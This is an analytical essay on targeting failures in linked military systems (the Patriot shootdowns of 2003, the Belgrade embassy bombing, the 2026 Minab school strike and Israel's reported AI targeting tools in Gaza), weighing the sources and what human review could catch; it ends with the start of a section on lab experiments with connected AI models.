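In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, defended the pilot, saying the pilot probably knew that a missile radar was tracking the jet but may not have known whose it was. IFF identifies aircraft to radars, not the other way around. Allied pilots had learned to fear Patriot lock-ons anyway. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes a history of the air war that describes aircrews dropping chaff, maneuvering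 hard and calling radar planes to get a Patriot to break its lock.

There are two accounts of how the F/A-18 was shot down near Karbala on April 2 as it returned to its carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command center, which labeled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was under attack. The matching reports made operators at all three places "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile," and the center ordered two launches.

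Hawley gives a different account. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. On April 2, electromagnetic interference created a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at whatever the system has classified as a missile, so one launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

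The accounts conflict over whether the radars detected a real aircraft and mislabeled it or reported a missile that did not exist. They may disagree less about the order to fire, since bringing the launchers to ready amounted to one. If Hawley is right, the precaution introduced after the first shootdown helped cause the second, through the same sort of mismatch that spoiled the breaching plan. The "ready" order was correct and correctly received, but its effect in the software differed from what the director meant by it.

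An Army board later decided that the director had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch, and it recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

Other evidence makes interference plausible. The Army command in charge of the Patriots reported that the mass of electronic equipment on the battlefield had confused radars and could have contributed to the shootdown, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* suggests how this might have happened. When two similar radars in the same mode track one aircraft, the first can pick up a pulse from the second that has bounced off the aircraft and process it as its own echo. If that pulse arrives a tenth of a millisecond late,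 a false target appears about 15 kilometers beyond the aircraft (light travels 30 kilometers in that time, and radar halves the distance because an echo makes a round trip). At certain altitudes and distances between the radars, the false target seems to move like a ballistic missile.

Postol calls this a hypothesis in his title. If it is correct, agreement between the two batteries was even weaker evidence of a real missile than it seemed, because each radar could have helped create the missile that the other appeared to detect.

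Douglas adds that crews at Patriot sites around the theater had experienced anomalies and had not told each other about them, which fits either account. The batteries near Karbala could exchange a false track in seconds, but their crews had no good way to learn what had gone wrong at other sites.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Patriot's software used no machine learning and followed rules that engineers had written. A 2026 paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) contrasts such software with models that learn from examples. With written rules, a given input always produces the same output, and engineers can trace why. Nobody writes a trained model's rules, and its performance on unfamiliar inputs can collapse without warning.

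Much of what went wrong in 2003 does not depend on this difference. The Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles were based on missiles from around the world, and they suited Kuwait about as badly as a model trained on images from the wrong country would. The crew saw a symbol that showed no uncertainty, and they had a minute to question it. A planning staff usually has longer, but the officer who approves a breach may also see only the final answer.

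The comparison does not extend to finding and repairing the fault. The Board could point to the criteria and say they were too broad. Before the war, an engineer could have compared them with the speeds and descent paths of coalition aircraft and listed the flights that would count as missiles if their transponders failed. Engineers cannot read such a list off a trained network. Testers have to try examples and hope they have chosen the right ones, and retraining the model to fix one error may introduce others.

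ARI also overstates how clear the older failures are in retrospect. Engineers can trace a rule only if someone recorded its inputs, and the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. More than 20 months after the F/A-18 was lost, Central Command's public summary still did not explain what had fooled the operators.

The Army had also been warned. Hawley writes that crews had reported close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, and that some of the same kinds of incident had occurred in operational tests before 2003. He had described the dangers of the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that no one had fixed Mode 4 even though it had performed badly in many exercises. After the 2003 war, the Army changed the training and added oversight of firing decisions, but as late as 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still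 occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

### Would a better connection have saved the Tornado?

The Tornado shootdown is a strong argument for connecting military systems, because most of the information the Patriot crew needed was available to someone else. The Cove notes that air traffic control had cleared the aircraft to land and that the other Tornado's transponder was working. None of this reached the battery. The Defense Science Board saw a general problem, which was that people assumed Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and AWACS radar planes routinely shared information, when a battery could be "very much alone." Any proposal to make tools safer by keeping them separate needs to address this case.

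But a connection would have had to work quickly, and McCarthy doubts that a voice call through the relay could have identified the aircraft in time. A data link could have shown the crew beforehand that the silent Tornado was friendly, provided that another unit had identified it and the software could match that unit's track to the battery's own. The Defense Science Board found that the links and the ability to match tracks were "simply not there" in 2003. Even with them, the crew would have had to believe the friendly label over the missile symbol, against their training. The Board of Inquiry judged that a fuller picture would have made the crew more likely to recognize the aircraft, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a much stronger claim.

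The F/A-18 shootdown is the counterexample. Those batteries were connected, and by Central Command's account the connection reinforced the mistake. The operators received another Patriot's assessment of the same airspace and the judgment of a headquarters that had accepted the first report. Air traffic control or a radar plane could have contradicted them, but a second battery was much less likely to, for the same reason that several reviews of one drone flight could not find the mines outside its pictures.

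After the second shootdown, the Air Force imposed an outside check by barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, without approval from its own controllers. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for controllers to approve a shot, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Against a better-armed enemy, the delay could have caused more deaths than the two shootdowns did.

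### The same flaw at every node

*Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), by the defense analyst Branko Ruzic, argues against relying on a network. Ruzic contends that the 2003 failure was in one battery's identification system, but that today it would recur at every node running the same AI model, faster than people could stop it.

The rules in the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had no defect unique to that battery. The criteria were generic, so any other battery that used them would presumably have made the same error with the same aircraft. The F/A-18 shootdown involved two batteries and a command center. Flaws were copied between systems before AI, but most of the about 60 fire units did not shoot at a friendly aircraft during the war.

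A copied flaw causes harm only when something triggers it. For the Tornado to be shot down, it had to be silent, descending in a particular way, and within range of a crew who could not check its identity. But a large network encounters rare conditions often. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If one observation in a million led to a shootdown, two million observations would produce two shootdowns on average. Ruzic is right that copying a model widely makes a rare flaw matter more, even if the nodes do not all fail together.

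The danger is greater when the nodes observe the same thing. Two copies of a model will normally produce the same output from the same image, and a commander may take the second report as confirmation of the first, as the officer in the breaching example could.

Copying also lets one correction go to every node once somebody has found the flaw, an advantage Ruzic does not mention. The Patriot sites of 2003 did not even pass on reports of their anomalies. For the correction to come soon enough, people must report oddities before anyone dies, and engineers must be able to tell which part of the system produced them. Ruzic calls for permanent logs and for authority to switch off a faulty model in the field, which would help with both.

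He describes a scenario but gives no measured failure rates. In the scenario, an AI system labels an allied convoy hostile with 92 percent confidence, and the operators accept the recommendation. A separate intelligence cell, working over slow voice radio, recognizes the convoy just before the strike. The radio connection stops the error because the cell identified the convoy without relying on the model.

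In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on friendly jets in the Red Sea, destroying one F/A-18 and narrowly missing another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). No one died. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the carrier strike group first realized that something was seriously wrong when its military lawyer noticed "blue tracks," the marking for friendly forces, on what others had identified as an enemy cruise missile, and someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

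## Old target records: Belgrade in 1999 and Minab in 2026

A wrong entry in a target database looks the same as a correct one and can last for years, whereas the false missile tracks of 2003 lasted for minutes. The US government has said that out-of-date records helped cause the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Officials have told reporters that out-of-date records also led to the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. The Belgrade bombing shows that old data can help cause a mistaken strike even when no AI is involved.

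### How the CIA located the wrong building

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, a US B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured about 20 other people. The CIA had proposed the target because it believed the building was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav military. The real headquarters was about 300 meters away.

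In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, Tenet (1999), then the CIA's director, explained the mistake to a House committee. The agency had the directorate's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but guided bombs need coordinates. An intelligence officer consulted three maps, but none showed the directorate. The officer then estimated its position with a technique the US military teaches for locating distant points on the ground.

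Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering had described the technique to the Chinese government a month earlier. In his account, in *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, the officer marked two hotels and a party headquarters whose addresses were known, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer then drew parallel lines from them to the boulevard and carried their street numbers across. This works only if parallel streets share one numbering sequence, with odd and even numbers on the same sides, which was not the case in New Belgrade.

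The rough position did harm because reviewers did not know it was rough. The CIA reviewed the proposal in three meetings without discussing how the officer had found the building, and the target folder included no caution about the method. Reviewers at the US European Command and the Pentagon therefore assumed that the location was accurate. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999), then deputy defense secretary, testified that senior officers would have questioned the location if the folder had described the method. Information about the estimate's uncertainty was lost at the first interface, much as it was for the mine detector's probabilities in the breaching example.

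Tenet says that the CIA did not normally assemble target folders with the coordinates of particular buildings and had no written procedure for doing so.

### Why the databases could not catch it

The wrong coordinates had another source, but the check that should have exposed them failed because it relied on old data. Staff searched several databases for any embassy, hospital, school or place of worship near the coordinates. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy still had it in Old Belgrade, about four miles away, although it had moved in 1996, so the searches raised no concerns.

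Pickering concedes that the target database and the "no-hit" list of protected buildings "were not independently constructed", so the old address had been copied from one to another. Consulting several databases therefore provided fewer independent checks than it seemed to.

The European Command's database review was weaker still. It compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those that a mapping analyst had entered in a database. Pickering and Tenet both call this process circular. It could have caught a typing error but not a wrong building, because both sets of coordinates came from the same estimate.

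Satellite images, a separate source, did not help either. The embassy had no flags, seals or other markings visible from above, so it looked like an office building. A check has to use evidence that would look different if the target were wrong. The phone book and the diplomatic list would have been more useful than satellite images here, because both listed the embassy's new address.

Many US officials had visited the new building, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its address, but nobody entered the address in the databases. Tenet explains that these databases exist "to catalog targets not non-targets", that embassies got little attention, and that maintenance is often the first thing cut when resources are tight. A search that returns no embassy at a location shows only that nobody has recorded one there, and treating that result as proof that there is no embassy repeats the breaching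 recommender's mistake.

Both errors were necessary for the bombing. The old embassy record would probably not have mattered if the officer had located the directorate correctly, and Tenet says reviewers would have recognized and corrected the officer's mistake if the record had been current. The record had been wrong for about three years without doing any harm, so nobody had a reason to notice the error.

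Hamre told the committee that the system for locating targets appeared to have worked 99.9 percent of the time, since this was the only such misidentification among 900 targets. That figure measures how often analysts found the right building. It is weak evidence of how often reviewers would catch a wrong one, and Hamre did not say how many location errors they had caught. The Pentagon had also not yet determined the cause of 14 of the campaign's 30 cases of unintended damage.

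### The officer who had doubts

One intelligence officer, whose regular duties had nothing to do with the target, doubted the location. The officer had heard about the target by chance and remembered seeing a few years earlier that the directorate was a block away. On Tuesday, May 4, the officer phoned the task force in Naples about the discrepancy, and that evening found information that supported the doubt. The officer then left for two days of training without passing this information on, unaware that the building was on the target list.

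Back in the office on Friday, May 7, the officer learned that the strike was planned for that night. The officer could not reach the first contact in Naples, and a second officer there said that the aircraft was already on its way. Staff in Europe later recalled the warning differently from how the officer meant it. They understood it to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate.

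Even this officer never suspected that the target was an embassy. But the officer's doubt was more useful than all the database searches combined, because it came from a source the databases had not copied. It reached only working-level staff, and Tenet says the senior managers who might have stopped the strike never heard of it.

### China's rejection of the explanation

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing* calls the US explanations "anything but convincing" and the conclusion that the bombing was a mistake unacceptable. China demanded a thorough investigation and severe punishment of those responsible. The Independent reported that Chinese state television broadcast a 15-minute rebuttal of Pickering's findings. The United States later agreed to pay $4.5 million for the casualties and $28 million for the damage to the embassy.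 According to Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade*, The Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken published a joint investigation in October 1999 that concluded the bombing was deliberate.

Pickering argued that the United States had no motive, since it needed China's help at the UN to end the war. He also argued that a conspiracy was inconceivable because the errors arose in separate places, some as early as 1997. The argument about motive is stronger, because a plotter who knew that the databases were out of date would not have had to arrange those errors, only to supply the wrong coordinates.

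The public details of how the officer located the building come from the government that bombed it, and they cannot establish what anyone intended. But if the databases held the old address, they could not have stopped the strike, whether somebody chose the building by accident or on purpose.

### What is established about Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, all identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor put the toll at 156.

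The physical evidence points to the United States. Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and ProPublica notes that no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. President Trump said on March 7, without giving evidence, that Iran was responsible. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, told Congress that the incident "correlated with a US strike", but said the school was on an active Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility.

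The school building had once belonged to that base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up to separate them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Reuters found that the school was listed in a local business directory and had a website with years of photographs of its pupils. Any record that still labeled the building as military was therefore about ten years out of date.

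How the school became a target is much less certain. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that the school site had been hit. In July, members of Congress were demanding the results of the investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The public account of the targeting process therefore rests almost entirely on unnamed officials.

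### What officials have told reporters

People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had labeled the school building a military target when it passed the record to Central Command. Investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* adds that Central Command used the DIA's information to create the coordinates. The DIA declined to comment during the investigation. Sources told The Washington Post (2026) that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

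These reports agree, but they are not fully independent, because all three news organizations cite people familiar with the same preliminary inquiry. The satellite images are better corroboration. They show that the building had changed, but not what the DIA's database recorded about it.

Later reports suggest that some of the people involved knew the data was old. In July CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) explains that the alerts to re-verify old intelligence were part of the software staff use to develop targets.

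The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report of a different failure. Years before the strike, an analyst had noticed changes at a site in Minab, but the note went unread because the military's systems did not exchange the information. Both accounts may be true. If so, the people who chose the targets received a general warning about age, which meant the building might have changed, but never saw the analyst's note, from which they could have learned that it had.

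### The dispute over AI's part

US forces used the Maven Smart System to plan the opening strikes, and Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Reports differ on what Claude did. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role, scanning and summarizing documents.

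Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. They say that AI in targeting mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, and that the base at Minab would have been a fixed target, probably on a list the military had compiled over decades. Reviewers normally check such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. Nobody has said publicly whether they asked for it before the Minab strike.

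That order of work is flawed because the software that is best at detecting changes runs only after a person has noticed one. A reviewer who sees a recent photograph of a building and a record that lists it as military has little reason to request a comparison with older photographs.

Albergotti's article appeared in March, before the reports of ignored warnings. In October, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. O'Connor writes that several news reports citing US officials list over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

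Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). Both companies have an interest in where the blame falls, as do the officials who blame the software or its users.

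Bloomberg's report and Albergotti's could both be right, though they seem to conflict. If Maven used a DIA record that labeled the school a military target, it could have recommended the site while working as designed, as the forecasting tool did with the clerk's 400 rounds. The error would have begun with the people who kept the record, and the software would have passed it on. Belgrade shows that an error in an old record can get through a target review even when no AI is involved.

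AI may still have made a difference at Minab. Staff may have looked less carefully because they expected the system to have checked the target, or a slower process might have given someone time to open a recent photograph. The evidence that could settle the question is probably in the military's logs, which might show whether Maven ranked the site, which warnings appeared, who dismissed them, and how long the last reviewer spent on the target.

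### Age, independence and time

In 1999 Hamre proposed that each target folder include a description of how the analyst had located the target. By the same reasoning, each record should include the date when somebody last verified it, and every tool that uses the record should preserve that date. A recent date on the file is not enough, because copying an old address into a new database can make the address look current.

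If CNN's sources are right, the Minab intelligence came with warnings about its age, and commanders set them aside. Systems therefore need a rule for handling old records, as well as dates on them. For example, the software could block an old record until someone has compared it with a new image and signed for the result. Commanders would need a way to override the rule in an emergency, but requiring a name and a reason would make it harder to do so for a thousand targets at once.

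The risk from old records is easy to underestimate because most of them are still correct. If one building in a thousand changed from military to civilian use each year, about ten of every 1,000 records that nobody had verified for ten years would be wrong. A commander could approve dozens of these records in a row without approving a wrong one.

Finding the ten might not take long. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare old and new images of a site and search the web for it, 1,000 sites take 500 hours. Twenty-one analysts working 12-hour shifts could finish in two days, about as long as reviewers have before a strike, according to Albergotti's sources. This assumes clear images and analysts who can read local sources, and some sites would take longer. Still, analysts could have done most of the work for fixed targets on an old list before the war.

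The analysts would also have to look outside the target database. In both cases, public sources contradicted the military's incorrect records. The Chinese embassy was in the phone book, and the school had a website. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI could help a great deal if it examines new images and public sources. If it only summarizes the file it is supposed to verify, it will repeat the European Command's circular check much faster.

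In 1999 NATO attacked about 900 targets in 78 days, or about 12 a day, while in 2026 the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target had three days between the first phone call and the bombing, which was not enough time to stop it. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators now have an "exceedingly small" window to review a target, and that mistakes will follow.

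But haste explains only the last part of the failure at Minab. The school had been separate from the base for about a decade, and the analyst's note was reportedly years old. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged. He thought AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error, and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterward.

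The United States gave China a detailed account of the Belgrade bombing within six weeks. The remedies included requiring government offices to report when a foreign embassy moves, a rule that would not have protected a school beside an Iranian base. Nine months after Minab, the Pentagon had published no comparable account. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether Central Command's new procedures address the old record, the unread note or the dismissed warnings.

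## Israel's linked targeting tools in Gaza

The fullest public account of a chain of AI targeting tools covers the first weeks of the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Israeli officers told journalists that one tool scored people on how likely they were to be militants, a second signaled when they were at home, and a third estimated how many civilians were in the house. The officers approved targets between these steps, sometimes in seconds. The Israeli military disputes much of this.

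Most of the account comes from *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), +972 also shared their accounts with The Guardian, so the two outlets' stories do not confirm each other. The documentary *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 soldiers, but its directors write that they had already published some of the testimony, so the original six may be among the 24. Human Rights Watch (2024) provides a partly separate check because it also studied presentations and data from the military.

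### From a score to a strike

The officers said that Lavender, the first tool, rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. At its peak, they said, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

Human Rights Watch describes a similar tool that the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, presented in 2023. The organization believes this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabeled learning, which starts with examples of people the military already suspects and a much larger group of people without confirmed labels. The algorithm never receives a set of confirmed civilians, so it may have trouble telling a militant from someone who communicates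 like one. One officer said that Lavender's training data also included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants, which would have taught Lavender to look for people like them.

Lavender is often confused with the Gospel, which nominates buildings and other structures. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's claim that the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Human Rights Watch, relying on media reports, lists suspected militants' family homes among the Gospel's targets. Either tool could therefore lead the military to the same house, and a match between them would be weak evidence that the target was correct if both had used the same surveillance data.

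A marked person was added to a tracking system such as "Where's Daddy?", which alerted an officer when the person entered the family home. Officers told Abraham that they bombed people at home because they were easier to find there. One said he had added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool for this kind of tracking, but did not confirm any other technical details.

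The third tool estimated how many civilians a strike would kill. According to the officers, it calculated how many people had lived in the house before the war, then reduced that number by the share of the neighborhood's residents who had supposedly left. Human Rights Watch found what appears to be related data in the source code of an Israeli military website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census.

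The officers said that the human check on a junior suspect was to confirm that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice. A senior officer, "B.", spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. The strike's expected civilian deaths then had to be within a set limit, a condition that The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* (2026) emphasizes. Two officers put the limit for a junior militant at 15 or 20 civilians in the first weeks, and B. said it dropped to five for a time.

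### What the 90 percent figure measured

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked at the peak would not have been affiliated with Hamas.

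The sample of 300 names was big enough to be useful, since chance alone would put the true figure between about 87 and 93 percent. A bigger problem is that the figure applied to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample, and B. said that officers attacked "at a lower threshold" on days when they ran short of targets. Suppose the error rate is 10 percent among the 20,000 highest-scoring people and 30 percent among the next 17,000. Lowering the threshold to take in both groups nearly doubles the overall error rate, to 19 percent, without any change to the software.

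The result of the check also depends on what counted as correct. Someone can be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing, and B. said that Lavender marked police and civil defense workers when officers defined an operative more broadly. It is also not publicly known what evidence the staff used for the check. If they looked at the same phone records that had produced the scores, they may have repeated some of Lavender's mistakes.

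### Errors after the score

Even an exact error rate for Lavender would measure only errors in the list of names. The outcome of a strike also depended on whether the phone still belonged to the listed person, whether that person was still at home, and who else was there.

Suppose the military carries out 1,000 strikes on people from the list, and 100 of those people are not militants. If 10 percent of the other 900 have given their phones to somebody else, the tracker can find 810. If 20 percent of those leave home between the alert and the bombing, only 648 strikes reach the intended militant. The rates for phones and for leaving home are invented, but they show how a list that is 90 percent correct could produce strikes that are only 65 percent correct. Multiplying the rates assumes that the errors are unrelated, and in Gaza they probably were not.

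Lavender and the tracker both rely on phone data. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man". Lavender could then give that person the operative's high score, and the tracker would follow the same phone to the wrong home. The mistaken identity would cause errors in two steps of the same strike, and the tracker's result would seem to confirm Lavender's.

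Location data also went out of date, as the records in Belgrade and Minab had, but within hours instead of years. One officer recalled a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved his family elsewhere by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. Three officers said they had witnessed a strike on a home when the target was not there. Human Rights Watch says neither cell-tower triangulation nor a phone's GPS is accurate enough by itself for a precision attack.

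The estimate of civilians could be right on average for a neighborhood but wrong for every house in it. If each house normally holds ten people and half the residents have left, the software, as the officers described it, would count five people in each house. But if families leave together, half the houses are empty and the other half still hold ten. When the tracker signals that a target is at home, that house isn't one of the empty ones, so it holds ten people. Because the software counts only five, the house would pass a limit of five when it should fail.

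The error would go the other way if the target had sent his family south and stayed behind alone. In either case, the alert is evidence about who is in the house, but the reported calculation did not use it. The calculation also could not account for displaced people who had moved in. One officer described bombing a house "without knowing that there were several families inside, hiding together."

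Phone data may have distorted this estimate too. The New York Times reported in October 2023 that the military was using phones to track the evacuation of northern Gaza, and an Israeli general told the paper that the system was not perfect. Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, and many people could not charge their phones. If the software counted a disconnected phone as a resident who had left, a blackout would have made a crowded area look empty. The military has not explained how it counted disconnected phones.

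In the officers' account, these errors do not explain all the civilian deaths. If the military accepts ten civilian deaths for each junior militant, 1,000 perfectly accurate strikes could kill 10,000 civilians. Abraham and Szor also argue that the military killed civilians intentionally, which the military rejects. Better software would not settle that dispute, because it would not lower a high limit on accepted civilian deaths.

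### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian that the "system" was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each strike. It told +972 that its tools only assist officers.

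The military's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, in which an Israeli officer described machine learning "for finding new terrorists". The anonymous officers therefore have support from within the military on this point. Their account of approvals has much less support, but it and the military's statement could both be accurate. The statement concerns what the military's rules require, while the officers described what they did during a few weeks when, they said, the army had given sweeping permission to skip the usual checks.

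The documentary *NAZA* renewed the argument, and on September 11, 2026, the IDF said that nobody could verify who its witnesses were or whether they had served. On September 24, a military official said that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had worked only in the first, with no access to later ones, according to i24NEWS's *IDF: 'NAZA' documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026). The two statements seem inconsistent, because the official described the roles of people whose service the IDF had said nobody could verify, though the military may have learned more in the meantime.

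The objection does not fit all the testimony, although a junior analyst might not know that someone else had rechecked a target. One of Abraham's original sources said he had personally authorized the bombing of hundreds of homes, and Abraham and Szor describe an officer who cleared strikes. The witnesses also have reasons to stay anonymous. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026) reports that the military's chief of staff threatened legal action against those involved in the film.

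*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the military's systems. The approval logs would be especially useful for showing whether analysts verified names independently. If they did, and about one name in ten was wrong, they should have rejected close to a tenth of the list, including many men. If they checked only for a male voice, nearly everyone they rejected would be a woman. The logs might also show how long each file was open and whether the analyst looked at any raw intelligence.

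To test the later steps, investigators would need records of the threshold in force each day, the time between the last location fix and the bombing, and the estimated number of civilians for each strike. They could compare those estimates with the names of the dead. Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where the military had used the tools, or what other intelligence it had combined with them.

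### When human approval stops an error

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, in part because it seems more neutral than a person. Human Rights Watch cites studies in which people kept relying on automated outputs even when other information contradicted them. B. may have been describing a similar tendency when he said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is serious because grieving and exhausted analysts also make mistakes, and no one has published their error rate. But it supports using the tool only if the tool makes fewer mistakes than they do.

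Automation bias occurs when analysts have the evidence and time to question a result but fail to do so. But much of what the officers reported does not fit that description, because they said the army did not ask them to look at the evidence. Training people to be more skeptical can reduce automation bias, but it would not help much under a procedure that allows 20 seconds and one question.

The voice check would have caught the error if a man had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother. An approver can catch a mistake only with information that would look different if the mistake were there. When a man has someone else's phone, a recent photograph or a conversation in which somebody uses his name might reveal the mistake. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target had that kind of information, a memory that did not come from the target file.

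Timing also limits what approval can catch, because an officer who approves a name in the afternoon cannot know where that person will sleep. One of Abraham's sources said officers sometimes checked the location again before a strike and sometimes relied on the target having been home in the last few hours. A second check would have caught some errors that even a thorough review of the name would miss.

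An approver also needs to be free to reject a target. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and another officer said it was not worth spending time on junior militants. Half an hour on each of 37,000 names would have taken 100 analysts, working 12-hour shifts, about 15 days. That is a lot of labor in a war, but skipping it was a choice about priorities. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argues that when officers approve targets in seconds, a human signature reveals very little about who is being killed or why. This seems right for the procedure the officers described, though not for the one in the military's directives.

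Finally, approvers can improve only if they learn about their mistakes. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence checked after each assassination whether the target was dead and how many civilians had been killed. The officers said the army dropped this step for junior suspects to save time, so they often did not know whom they had killed. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the military denies ignoring the results of its strikes. If the officers are right, a man who died because he was carrying someone else's phone could have stayed in the records as a militant, and an analyst who had approved many such strikes would have had no reason to change how they made decisions.

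## Experiments on connected AI models

In a laboratory, researchers can replace one component of a connected system, leave the rest alone and compare the results. They can also plant an error and measure how far it spreads. Investigators of real incidents can only infer such effects, because they cannot, for example, repeat the strikes in Gaza with a more reliable phone tracker to find out how many would have ended differently. Few of the laboratory experiments use military tasks, however, and many use AI models that are now old.

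### Repairing one component at a time

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a program that captions photographs using three components in a chain. A visual detector lists words for the objects and activities it recognizes. A language model, far simpler than today's, combines those words into 500 possible captions without access to the photograph. A reranker then compares the captions with the photograph and picks one.

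The researchers wanted to know which component was most worth improving before anyone improved it. They paid people online to correct one component's output for 1,000 photographs, fed the corrected output into the rest of the program, and paid people to judge the resulting captions. The full set of corrections cost $1,850.
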